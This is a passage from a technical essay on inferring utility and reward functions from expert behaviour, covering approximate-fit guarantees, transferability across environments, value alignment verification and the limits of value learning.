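1. Find an optimal policy for the current utility function in each estimated environment.
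2. Simulate this policy many times and record how often it ends with each total.
3. Subtract how often the expert ends with each total, and add up the differences over all environments.
4. Lower the utility of totals that the optimal policies reach more often than the expert does, and raise the utility of totals that the expert reaches more often.
5. Replace the result with the closest function that rises with the total, is no steeper than L and has the required values at both ends.

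This method, called *projected gradient descent*, outputs the average of all the utility functions along the way. It works because the sum of the gaps is a convex function of U, so the search cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best. The differences in step 3 are the slope of this function.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that after a number of rounds proportional to N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴, the result's gaps very likely add up to at most ε. This requires as much data as checking all candidates at once with CATY-UL.

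The guarantee for TRACTOR-UL assumes that one utility function in the class makes the expert's policy optimal in every environment. Lazzati and Metelli describe the same setting for CATY-UL, but its guarantee covers only how accurately the gaps are measured and holds even if no such function exists. An observer can therefore use CATY-UL to reject a candidate without assuming that any other candidate fits.

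Applying TRACTOR-UL to the prize example shows what happens when there is no common utility function. Suppose the search starts at x = 0.3 and changes x by 0.1 for each unit of difference. In environment A, the optimal policy gambles but the expert takes the small prize, so x rises. In B, both gamble, so x needs no correction. After two rounds, x reaches 0.5. If x were any higher, the optimal policy in B would take the small prize while the expert gambled, and the corrections from the two environments would cancel.

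A search that started at 0.8 would stay there for the same reason. In both cases the sum of the gaps is 0.4, and nothing in the utility function indicates a conflict. Because the sum is convex, the search still approaches the lowest possible sum. To use TRACTOR-UL as a test for a common utility function, the observer would have to check the final sum.

### What the simulations found

Lazzati and Metelli ran TRACTOR-UL on the choices of one of the 15 laboratory members in their study. They tried six step sizes from 0.01 to 10,000, and 100 worked best. They explain that many utility functions fit behaviour in a single environment, and that step 5 cancels most of the effect of a small change. Different starting points led to different final utility functions.

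They also tested the algorithm on simulated experts in random environments with up to 1,000 states and 20 actions, and in collections of 5 and 20 environments. The algorithm needed more rounds with more environments, but not with more states or actions, as the theory predicts. With several environments, the best step size was 1. They built each simulated expert from a single S-shaped utility function and some noise, so these tests don't show how the algorithm behaves when the environments conflict.

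A further experiment with the 15 participants comes closer to testing for a common utility function. Each participant answered eight questions about what chance of winning €5,000 would be as good as a smaller guaranteed amount. Lazzati and Metelli used the answers to construct a utility function for each person and measured how well it explained that person's choices in the five-step problem. They calculated how far the choices fell short of the best attainable expected utility, as a percentage of that best value.

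| Utility function | Average gap | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own answers | 22% | 0% | 76% |
| Square root of the total | 13% | 1% | 30% |
| The total itself | 28% | 1% | 62% |
| Square of the total | 45% | 1% | 91% |

For some people, one utility function explained both sets of choices well. For four of the 15, however, the gap was more than 30%.

The square root seems to do better than people's own answers, but at least part of the difference probably comes from the measure, because percentages can mislead when the utility functions have different shapes. If someone earns exactly half the best possible amount, with no risk involved, the gap is 50% if utility is the total itself, 29% if it is the square root and 75% if it is the square, although the behaviour is the same. For all 15 participants, the gap for the square root was no larger than the gap for the total,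 which was no larger than the gap for the square.

### Limited data, mistakes and real conflicts

Limited data can produce a positive gap even if the expert is perfectly consistent. Lazzati and colleagues show that an observer who knows each gap to within ε can choose which kind of error to avoid. Accepting estimated gaps up to Δ + ε keeps every reward function whose true gap is at most Δ, but may also keep some with true gaps up to Δ + 2ε. Accepting only estimated gaps up to Δ − ε excludes every reward function whose true gap exceeds Δ, but may also exclude some with true gaps just above Δ − 2ε. More data makes ε smaller, so this source of error shrinks towards zero.

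If an expert departs from the entropy-regularised model in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, more demonstrations do not remove the resulting error. Extra randomness is harmless in this model, because an expert who is more random than the observer assumes behaves exactly like one with smaller rewards, so only the scale of the inferred rewards is wrong.

Imperfect behaviour can be informative if the observer knows how large the mistakes can be. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, study an optimal expert together with others who fall short by at most a known amount ξ. Their motivating example is a racing team that observes both professional and less experienced drivers. Suppose the optimal expert takes action 1 in some state, another expert takes action 2, and the two actions don't affect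 what happens later. The optimal expert's choice shows that action 1 is at least as good as action 2, and the other expert's choice shows that it is better by at most ξ. The second expert adds information only if they act differently from the first and ξ is small enough to exclude some rewards.

Kim and colleagues extend this approach to cases where nobody is optimal. In one simulation, travellers crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, and each traveller knew only one of them. Under the recovered reward, the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy by 0.389 with one traveller and by 0.043 with all 20. For a maximum-entropy method that combined all the data, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method assigned high rewards to what the travellers did often, including their detours.

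These results depend on the declared limits being correct. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually while checking how well the reward performs. In their class, tightening the limits cannot reveal a conflict, because constant rewards always remain.

Lazzati and colleagues also allow for an expert who is known to fall short by at least a given amount. This lower bound excludes constant rewards, under which nobody falls short. It also makes the search harder, because the remaining rewards need not form a convex set. In the example with 1,000 states and one exception, the possible values of θ can split into two intervals, one negative and one positive.

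An independent limit on the expert's mistakes also lets the observer recognise a real conflict, which the observer can't do from the gap alone. In the prize example, the smallest workable tolerance is 0.2. If the expert never loses more than 0.1 through mistakes in either environment, no value of x explains both choices, even approximately. If the expert can lose up to 0.3 this way, the same choices are compatible with a common utility function.

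Without such a limit, the observer can repeat the choices. At least one of the two choices is a mistake whatever x is, so an expert who makes the better choice more than half the time in each environment would choose this pair less than half the time. If the expert chooses it almost every time, occasional slips are not a good explanation. The observer can also change the odds to make the mistakes larger. If the expert still declines the gamble at 95% and accepts it at 40%, the smallest workable tolerance rises from 0.2 to 0.275.

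A small tolerance doesn't always mean that the conflict is unimportant. The Allais choices need a tolerance of zero because exact indifference can explain them. Suppose the chance of 5 million in environment B were 9% instead of 10% and the expert still made the same choices. If winning nothing has utility 0 and winning 5 million has utility 1, a tolerance of 0.005 would be enough. An observer who allowed for mistakes of 0.01 would accept a common utility function, even if the expert made the same two choices every time because certainty mattered in one environment and not in the other.

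## Which guarantees survive when the fit is only approximate?

A utility function that makes every observed policy exactly optimal can come with three guarantees. It ranks two policies in a new environment as the expert would whenever the data determine that ranking. If the fit is strict, maximising the function in an observed environment reproduces the expert's behaviour there. If two entropy-regularised experts act in sufficiently different environments, the function gives the right policy in every other environment. Each guarantee weakens once the observer accepts small optimality gaps, by an amount that depends on both the environments and the size of the gaps.

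### An error bound for settled comparisons

The data settle a new comparison when its occupancy difference g is a sum Σ w δ of observed differences with no negative weights. Suppose g compares the predicted policy with an alternative, and the expert's utility function r leaves a gap of at most ε in each observed comparison, so that r · δ ≥ −ε. Then

r · g = Σ w (r · δ) ≥ −ε Σ w.

The predicted policy therefore falls short of the alternative by at most ε times the sum of the weights. If the observer instead limits the sum of the gaps to Δ, the shortfall is at most Δ times the largest total weight on any one environment.

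In the earlier example with observed choices at 60% and 80%, the weights for a new choice between the small prize and a 50% chance of the large one were 1.5 and 0.5, so taking the small prize can lose at most 2ε in utility. The loss can reach 2ε, but only if the utility function rates getting nothing above the large prize by 10ε. If the observer fixes the value of nothing at 0 and the value of the large prize at 1, the first observed choice implies that the small prize is worth at least 0.6 − ε, so it still beats the 50% chance for any ε below 0.1. A small tolerance leaves a prediction unchanged if every exact fit supports it by a clear margin.

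The same bound applies within a single environment. The weights on the one-step comparisons are then the alternative policy's discounted visits, which add up to at most 1/(1 − γ). So with γ = 0.9, if changing the action for one step never gains more than ε, no other policy gains more than 10ε.

All this assumes that the expert has a utility function in the class and that its gaps are within the tolerance. In the first example of a conflict, a tolerance of 0.2 leaves only the value 0.7 for the small prize, which seems to settle almost every other choice among the three prizes. But this precision comes only from choosing the smallest tolerance that works. With 0.3, any value from 0.6 to 0.8 fits.

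### Choices that rarely take effect

When the data don't settle a comparison, an observer who acts on the wrong fit can lose utility even with no tolerance. Suppose two exact observations place the value x of the small prize between 0.6 and 0.8, and the new choice is between the small prize and a 70% chance of the large one. An observer who takes the small prize loses 0.1 if x is 0.6, and one who gambles loses 0.1 if x is 0.8. A tolerance of ε in each observed choice widens the range for x to between 0.6 − ε and 0.8 + ε, so the worst loss rises to 0.1 + ε.

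Now suppose a machine carried out the expert's observed choices only 1% of the time and otherwise gave nothing. The gap in the first choice is then 0.01 × (0.6 − x), so a tolerance of 0.001 allows x to be as low as 0.5. By the same reasoning, x can be as high as 0.9, so the worst loss in the new choice is 0.2.

| Tolerance | Worst loss if the observed choices always took effect | Worst loss if they took effect 1% of the time |
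|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.2 |
| 0.002 | 0.102 | 0.3 |
| 0.006 | 0.106 | 0.7 |

In the last row, every value of x from 0 to 1 fits the rarely effective choices, so the observer learns nothing about x from them. Yet every fit has a gap of at most 0.006, which looks excellent on a scale from 0 to 1.

The error bound behaves the same way. Making the observed choices 100 times less likely to take effect divides their occupancy differences by 100, so the weights must be 100 times as large. For the choice at 50%, the weights become 150 and 50, and the bound rises from 2ε to 200ε.

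An observer who knows how rarely the choices took effect could use a tolerance 100 times smaller. This would be a mistake if the tolerance is meant to allow for carelessness, because people have less reason to be careful when a choice hardly matters.

### Nearly optimal under one fit, poor under another

Lazzati and Metelli prove that choosing any policy that is nearly optimal under a function that fits can go wrong even in the observed environment. In their example, the expert can take a reward of 0.5 for certain, a 9% chance of a reward of 1, or nothing. The expert takes the certain reward. Two increasing utility functions, on a scale from 0 to 2, fit this choice exactly.

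| Option | Value under the first function | Value under the second function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain | 0.1 | 1.099 |
| 9% chance of 1 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The first function gives the gamble the same utility as the expert's choice, but under the second, gambling loses 1, which is half the scale. A policy that gambles but sometimes chooses nothing can therefore fall short by any small amount under the first function and by at least 1 under the second.

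The first function fits only weakly, but requiring a strict fit would not be enough. If we lower its value for a reward of 1 from about 1.11 to 1.1, the gamble is worth 0.099, and the expert's choice is strictly best by 0.001. But the gamble is still nearly optimal under this function and still loses 1 under the other.

A large margin limits the loss. Suppose that, under the fitted function, the expert's policy is better by at least m than every deterministic policy that behaves differently. Any policy is equivalent to a random choice among deterministic policies, so a policy within η of the best puts a probability of at most η/m on the alternatives. If the expert's policy is optimal under the expert's own utility function, and no policy loses more than D under that function, then the near-optimal policy loses at most ηD/m under it. In the modified example, η and m are both 0.001, so the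 bound is no better than D.

Lazzati and Metelli point out that the observer can avoid the problem in an observed environment by copying the expert. The observer can't do this in a new environment, where there is no behaviour to copy.

### A rank condition that barely holds

For entropy-regularised experts, two environments determine the reward up to a constant if the matrix M has rank 2S − 1 for S states. A tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can change whether this condition holds.

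Rolland and colleagues therefore set a threshold for σ, the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix. Suppose every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, which measures the most that the error can stretch a vector of length 1. The true rank is then 2S − 1 whenever

σ > ε √(2A) max(γ₁, γ₂),

where A is the number of actions. This works because an error in a matrix cannot move any singular value by more than the norm of the error, and stacking A actions for two environments multiplies the norm by at most √(2A). (Their theorem calls σ an eigenvalue, but the proof uses the singular value.) If σ is below the threshold, the test is inconclusive.

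With 5 actions and discount factors of 0.9, σ must exceed about 2.8ε. The required number of samples grows as 1/ε². For 18 states, about 12 million sampled transitions per action in each environment guarantee an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, although fewer may be enough in practice.

Passing this test shows that the two experts' exact policies would determine the reward. It shows little about what an observer could infer from slightly wrong policies. In the earlier example with a warm and a cold room, the policies at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 implied that staying in the warm room was worth 1.66 more than staying in the cold one. If the second environment instead has γ = 0.51, its expert's odds of staying are about 4.07 to 1 in the warm room and 1 to 2.03 in the cold one, barely different from 4 to 1 and 1 to 2 in the first environment. The rank is full whether the second γ is 0.9 or 0.51,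 and exact policies give 1.66 either way.

Suppose that, in the second environment, the observer overestimates the odds of staying in the warm room by 1% and underestimates the odds of staying in the cold room by 1%. The inferred reward difference changes by about 0.01 with γ = 0.9, but rises from 1.66 to 2.12 with γ = 0.51. An observer who used the reward inferred at γ = 0.51 to predict behaviour at γ = 0.9 would expect odds of about 12 to 1 and 1 to 6, instead of 8 to 1 and 1 to 4.

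Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where the recovered reward is the opposite of the true one. There are two states, and the expert gets a reward of 1 for each step in state 1. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action raises the chance of staying in state 0 from 25% to 25% + β, and actions have no other effect. The rank condition holds for every β above zero, but the opposite reward still fits the first expert perfectly and, when β is small, the second almost perfectly.

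With β = 0.01, the second expert avoids that action about 50.2% of the time in state 0, whereas the opposite reward predicts 49.8%. The observer would need about 130,000 choices in that state to tell the two apart with 95% confidence. In a third environment, the expert can choose whether to leave state 0 for state 1 and then stays in state 1 forever. The true reward favours leaving and the opposite reward favours remaining, so the wrong choice costs 4.81 in discounted reward and bonuses. (The paper's formula for the third environment swaps the two states. As printed, it would give a loss of about 1.1.)

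### Measuring how much two environments differ

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank condition with angles. In each environment, the reward changes that never affect behaviour form a space with S dimensions, one for each free number v(s). The two experts' exact policies determine the reward up to a constant when the two spaces share only the constant rewards.

The *principal angles* measure how close the two spaces come to sharing more than the constant rewards. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one space and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The first angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constant rewards. The rank condition holds exactly when the second angle is above zero.

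Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour vary only the transition probabilities, but the same calculation works for the two rooms, where only the discount factor differs. The second principal angle is arctan γ₂ − arctan γ₁, which is about 15° for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 but less than half a degree for 0.5 and 0.51.

Each expert's behaviour can be pictured as placing the reward in a narrow strip around a line. Two strips overlap in a diamond, which is small if the lines cross at a wide angle and long and thin if they cross at a narrow one. The angle matters because a reward at the far end of a long diamond fits both experts but is far from the true one. If each strip extends a distance h on either side of its line and the lines cross at an angle θ, the far end is h / sin(θ/2) from the centre.

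For entropy-regularised experts, the optimality gap is roughly proportional to the square of the distance between two rewards, ignoring changes that don't affect behaviour. More exactly, it lies between a and b times the squared distance, for some positive constants a and b. If both experts have a gap of at most ε under the recovered reward, each strip has h = √(ε/a). The recovered reward is then within √(ε/a) / sin(θ/2) of the true one, apart from a constant, where θ is the second principal angle. In any environment, a policy that is optimal for the recovered reward therefore loses at most

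(b/a) × ε / sin²(θ/2).

The factor 1 / sin²(θ/2) is about 56 for rooms with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and about 63,000 for 0.5 and 0.51. The angle, unlike a rank, changes gradually with the transition probabilities, so the observer can estimate it from data.

The constants can make the guarantee useless in practice. With 18 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9, a bonus weight of 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, these values alone contribute a factor of about 4 × 10²⁰ to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's formula. Measuring randomness with Tsallis entropy instead reduces the factor to about 2 × 10¹¹. The formula covers the worst case, and they leave open how far it can be improved. The guarantee also weakens as the expert becomes less random, because a nearly deterministic policy gives less information about how much better one action is than another.

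The experiments used two simulated experts in a windy grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. The recovered reward was then tested in a grid with a south wind, and in a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction from before. With stronger winds, the second principal angle increased and the recovered reward performed better in both new grids.

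A second result covers an observer who has seen only one expert. The loss in a new environment is at most the larger of two terms. One is proportional to the expert's gap, and the other to the squared sine of the *largest* principal angle between the observed environment and the new one. The second term remains even if the fit is perfect. It is small when the two environments have similar transition probabilities, but the general bound on the sine is loose. With 18 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.9, it is 17 times the spectral norm of the difference in transition probabilities. So a reward learned from one expert is safe only in environments close to the one observed, and an observer who wants a reward that works everywhere needs to see experts in two very different environments.

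### How many demonstrations are enough?

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give an algorithm that looks for the reward with the smallest sum of gaps, using the same kind of search as TRACTOR-UL. With K experts, it brings every expert's gap below ε with high probability if the number of demonstrations from each expert is proportional to K/ε², up to a logarithmic factor. The number of search rounds is proportional to K²/ε².

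Combining this with the bound for two experts shows that, to keep the loss in new environments below a fixed level, the observer has to reduce ε in proportion to sin²(θ/2). The number of demonstrations therefore grows as 1 / sin⁴(θ/2), so halving a small angle multiplies it by about 16. Choosing a second environment that differs more from the first may take much less effort than watching the experts for longer.

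These guarantees assume that the experts share a reward in the class. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour relax this assumption by adding an error term for how far the experts fall short of optimal under the supposed shared reward.

They expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain for experts who don't randomise, unless the observer restricts the class of rewards or makes further assumptions about which rewards fit. For such experts, a small gap does not show that two rewards are close. The observer can still use the weighted bound, but only for comparisons the data determine.

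### Testing whether a robot shares a known reward

Checking a robot's behaviour against a known reward is easier than inferring an unknown one. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) study a person who knows their own reward function and wants a short test of whether a robot acts according to it. They call a robot's policy *ε-value aligned* if, from every starting state, its expected return under the person's reward function is at most ε below that of the best policy.

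The exact test assumes that the robot maximises a weighted sum of features that the person also uses. In each state, the person compares every optimal action with every suboptimal one, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, and lists the differences in discounted features. If the robot's weights give every difference a strictly positive value, every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the person. The values must be strictly positive because otherwise a robot with all its weights at zero would pass. Many of these comparisons are usually redundant. In a small grid where the robot had to reach a goal without entering the water, two questions about which of two routes it preferred were enough.

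Brown and colleagues drop questions where the estimated difference in value is less than ε, because an ε-value aligned robot could answer them wrongly. But without these questions, a robot can pass the test and still lose the person much more than ε. Suppose the person values option A at 1, and option B leads to a further choice between C, worth 0, and D, worth −0.01. The exact test checks whether the robot prefers A to "B then C", and whether it prefers C to D. With ε = 0.05, the test omits the second question. A robot that values A at 1, C at 0 and D at 2 then passes, but it chooses B and then D, so the person loses 1.01, about 20 times ε.

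A question comparing A with "B then D" would catch this robot. The exact test can omit that question because the answers to the other two imply the right answer, but this inference fails if either of them is dropped. An approximate test therefore needs to compare whole courses of action, including some that the exact test could leave out.

Brown and colleagues tried approximate tests in a driving simulator, using questions about which of two routes was better. When the preferences came from a simulated person with a known reward, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them used 6 of the 100 questions the person had answered. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

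They also prove that two specially designed environments can verify ε-value alignment in every environment with the same states. The person's rewards depend only on the state and range from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. As in Amin and Singh's method, the robot can stay in any other state forever or take a gamble that moves it permanently to either the best state or the worst. In the first environment, the chance of reaching the best state is ε(1 − γ)/2 below the current state's reward, so the robot should stay. In the second, the chance is above the reward by the same amount, so the robot should gamble. For a state with reward 0.7, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the chances are 69.5% and 70.5%.

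If the robot answers correctly everywhere, its rewards, when put on the same scale as the person's, differ from them by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in any state. This can change a policy's total value by at most ε/2. In the worst case, the best policy looks worse by ε/2 and the robot's policy looks better by ε/2, so the robot's policy is worse than the best one by at most ε. If the environments have different discount factors, γ must be the highest of them. A completely indifferent robot could pass the test by luck, so we also have to assume that the robot's reward is not constant.

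These environments remain informative when the fit is only approximate. Suppose that from each starting state the robot earns up to t less than the best possible total under its own reward, which also runs from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. Each choice is permanent, so a small error in a state's reward greatly changes the value of staying there. Allowing this shortfall therefore adds at most t(1 − γ)/γ to the possible error in each state's reward and at most 2t/γ to the loss in other environments. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most about ε + 2.2t.

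### Checking the stakes before relying on a fit

A small gap in the observed environments limits the loss in a new one only if the observed choices strongly tested the trade-offs that matter there. Before choosing a policy for the new environment, the observer can check this with the linear program that compares two policies, now including every utility function within the tolerance. If the expert's own utility function is within the tolerance, the program gives the most that the planned policy can lose to each alternative. A large dual weight on an observation means that a small error in it can change this maximum loss substantially.

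Suppose an observer watches a driver on quiet roads, where no choice changes the chance of a collision by more than one in a million. The observer measures utility in minutes of travel time and accepts gaps of up to 0.1 minutes. The estimate of how much the driver wants to avoid a collision could then be wrong by 100,000 minutes without producing a larger gap. In heavy traffic, where a choice might change the chance of a collision by one in a thousand, the same error could make a single decision worse by the equivalent of 100 minutes. Watching the driver longer on quiet roads would make the measured gaps more accurate, but a few choices in heavy traffic would reveal much more about how the driver weighs time against safety.

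## What does passing or failing the test say about human values?

A car that learns a driver's preferences on quiet roads will eventually have to drive in heavy traffic, where nobody has shown it what to do. *Value learning* is the attempt to infer what people want so that machines can act on it in such situations. Copying people's policies would not be enough there, so the machine needs a utility function, which helps only if it still applies in the new situation.

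The 2026 review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Pranjal Rawat and John Rust, gives an example of the benefit. Researchers used demonstrations to train two programs to control a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled two of its legs. The program that imitated the demonstrations failed completely, while the one using a learned reward developed a new crawling gait. Barnes and colleagues inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

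*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that methods for training AI systems on human feedback also assume that a reward or utility function describes people's preferences well. These methods learn the function from people's comparisons of outputs instead of from observing how people act, but the function still has to guide the system in cases that nobody compared.

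### What a learner returns when no function fits

A learner that minimises the largest optimality gap still returns an answer for the expert who chose a small prize over a 90% chance of a large one, but chose a 50% chance of the large prize over the small one. It assigns the small prize a value of 0.7, which predicts both choices incorrectly.

Many current methods assume *Boltzmann rationality* instead. For a single choice, this is the entropy-regularised expert's formula with β in place of 1/λ. A higher β means the person picks the better option more reliably. With β = 10, the best-fitting value is again 0.7, and the model then gives each of the expert's choices a probability of only 12%. If the expert makes both choices 100 times, the standard error of the learner's estimate falls to about 0.02.

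The learner might also estimate β from the data. Whatever the small prize is worth, the log-odds of the two observed choices add up to −0.4β, so for any positive β the model gives at least one of them a probability below one half. The best fit is therefore β = 0, which means the expert picks each option with equal probability. The learner would reach this conclusion even if the expert had made the same two choices 100 times in a row. In both cases, someone would have to compare the predicted and observed frequencies to notice the problem.

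### Mistakes and false beliefs

A failed test shows that at least one of the observer's assumptions is wrong, but not which one. The same choices could come from an expert who values the small prize at 0.95 and made a mistake with the 50% gamble, or from one who values it at 0.3 and made a mistake with the 90% gamble.

Random slips average out if the observer watches a choice often enough, but systematic errors don't. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. An observer can look for such errors by changing the wording or order of the options while keeping the environment the same. If the person's choice reliably changes,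 a utility function on outcomes alone cannot strictly explain the change.

Not every bias can explain every conflict. People often misjudge high and low probabilities, which is a standard explanation of the Allais choices. But this bias can't explain the choices at 90% and 50% if the expert regards a 90% chance as better than a 50% chance, because the small prize would have to be worth at least as much as the 90% gamble and at most as much as the 50% gamble.

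A false belief about just one environment could explain the two choices. Suppose the expert suspects that the organisers of the first gamble cheat, making the chance of winning 45% instead of 90%. Any value of the small prize between 0.45 and 0.5 then explains both choices. The observer can test this by letting the expert watch many draws of the first gamble. If the expert starts to accept it, the belief was probably the cause.

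Behaviour generally contains too little information to determine both preferences and beliefs. With 10 states and 4 actions, a policy consists of 30 independent numbers, while beliefs about the transition probabilities alone consist of 360. Economists therefore usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust note that inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly rely on this assumption if they never estimate the transition probabilities.

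If the observer knows the reward, behaviour can reveal beliefs instead. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust cite, Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they inferred from the direction of the serves how players thought direction affected their chances. They attribute the players' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs. An observer who wants to discover someone's values can't start by assuming them, but could first study the person's beliefs in games with known rewards. This works only if the person misjudges other situations in the same way.

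Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, separate goals from beliefs by asking people to compare short clips of behaviour. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly but wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid reappears on the right, next to the treasure. The person therefore prefers a clip where the robot moves left. A learner that has the true layout and assumes the person knows it infers that the left edge itself is valuable.

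Their model instead scores each clip by

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T),

where V(s_T) is what the person expects to follow from the clip's final state. Two clips that end in the same state have the same V, so a preference between them depends only on the rewards. Comparisons between clips with different endings then reveal V, including any false beliefs behind it. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers a reward function with the right preferences if the person imagines how every clip continues in one consistent way. They also assume that such a reward function exists, so the method can correct for false beliefs but can't establish that the person has a common utility function.

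### An objective of the wrong form

Someone who fails the test may be choosing well but pursuing something that the observer's class of functions can't express. This may be true of the 10 of 15 participants in Lazzati and Metelli's study who let past winnings affect their choices. The study used a five-step game with four levels, and players started at the second-lowest. At each step, they could stay at their level and collect a payment, try to climb without being paid, or collect double the payment and risk falling. The researchers asked each participant what they would do in 33 situations that differed in the level, the step and the money already won.

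At the fourth step on the starting level, the best continuations offer these choices:

| Action at the fourth step | Further winnings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | €90 for certain | €90 |
| Collect double | €120 with probability 80%, otherwise €60 | €108 |
| Try to climb | €200 with probability 1/3, otherwise €60 | €107 |

Earlier winnings don't affect any of these numbers, so a person who maximises expected money should choose the same action whether they have won nothing or €400. Someone who is cautious when poor and bolder when rich could choose differently in the two cases while maximising a single utility function of the total. The questions were hypothetical, so the participants might have chosen differently with real money at stake.

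It is harder to explain why some participants' answers about single gambles predicted their choices in the game so badly. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't apply their preferences about single gambles to problems with several steps, which would make the mismatch a planning error. The participants might also have cared about something in the game that was absent from the single gambles.

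The observer can test for an effect of past winnings by varying them while keeping the future options the same. The observer can also test whether attitudes to risk cause a conflict by removing chance from the environments. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, without chance, their risk-sensitive expert behaves exactly like one who maximises the total reward, so a conflict that persists in such environments must have another cause.

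Someone might prefer €100 today to €110 tomorrow, but €110 in 31 days to €100 in 30 days. No constant discount factor explains both choices, because adding 30 days to both options multiplies their values by the same number, so it can't change which one the person prefers. *Hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward after t days by 1 + kt, explains both choices with k = 0.2, for example. The formula doesn't determine whether a machine should treat the person's impatience today as one of their values or as a mistake to correct.

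### Changed values and several people

If the observer saw the expert's two choices a year apart, the expert's values may have changed in between. The observer can offer the first choice again. If the expert now accepts the 90% gamble, a value of at most 0.5 for the small prize explains all the expert's current behaviour. The expert could also have learned something about the gamble, so the observer needs to check for changed beliefs too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that once preferences change, it is unclear what it means to act in line with them. Even if the observer correctly identifies what changed, that doesn't settle whether a machine should follow the old values or the new ones.

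Data from several people can also fail the test when each person is perfectly consistent. Suppose three friends share an account for ordering food. One prefers Indian to Thai to Italian, another prefers Thai to Italian to Indian, and the third prefers Italian to Indian to Thai. They take equal turns choosing between two cuisines, and the observer sees each choice but not who made it. For each pair, two of the three friends agree, so they choose Indian over Thai, Thai over Italian, and Italian over Indian two thirds of the time each. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality then assigns all three cuisines the same utility, although none of the friends is indifferent. Recording who placed each order would solve the problem. Without names, the observer could still check whether orders from the same evening are more consistent with each other than orders from different evenings.

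### Values and ways of choosing

Each of these checks depends on some assumption about how the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone can never supply all of these assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. The observer sees only the policy p(R), and many pairs produce the same one. For example, someone in a room with two buttons might press the one that leads to a warm room for any of these reasons:

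| Values | Way of choosing |
|---|---|
| Prefers warmth | Picks the best option |
| Prefers cold | Picks the worst option |
| Has no preferences | Goes to the warm room regardless of values |
| Likes pressing that button | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |

Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a person's planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. A machine that tries to help the person could therefore do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. Suppose the machine chooses between two rooms whose rewards can be anywhere from −1 to 1. If it always chooses the same room, it could lose 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case loss to 1, and no strategy can reduce it further.

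Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit equally well, does little to identify the right one here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Since running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last two explanations in the table need only a few instructions beyond a description of the policy, so they are among the simplest possible. The first two are almost as simple as each other, since a short instruction to reverse both the values and the way of choosing turns one into the other.

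They also argue that a realistic account of a person is more complex than these alternatives. It has to specify the size of every bias, including why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also depends on judgements about what counts as a mistake, which differ between cultures and can change with the order in which questions are asked. This claim about complexity is a conjecture, but the problem of reversed values doesn't depend on it. The formal results assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

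### Do more environments answer the argument?

Armstrong and Mindermann say that observing a person in many environments need not resolve this ambiguity. It helps partly in the example with two buttons. Suppose the observer swaps the wiring and the person switches buttons to reach the warm room again. This rules out the last explanation, because a person who cared only about the immediate reward of pressing a button would have no reason to switch.

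Passing the test doesn't rule out the other explanations. Someone who prefers cold and always picks the worst option by their own standards goes to the warm room however the buttons are wired. So does someone who has no preferences but follows the rule "go where it is warm". Looking for the simplest explanation doesn't help either. If a preference for warmth gives the shortest description of the behaviour in all environments, building that preference into the planner and setting the reward to zero makes the description hardly any longer.

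Passing a demanding test therefore supports only the conclusion that the person behaves as if pursuing warmth. To conclude that the person values warmth, the observer must also make what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, for example that people usually choose what is better by their own standards. This assumption is plausible, but when someone fails the test, it may be too vague to determine which of two conflicting choices was the mistake.

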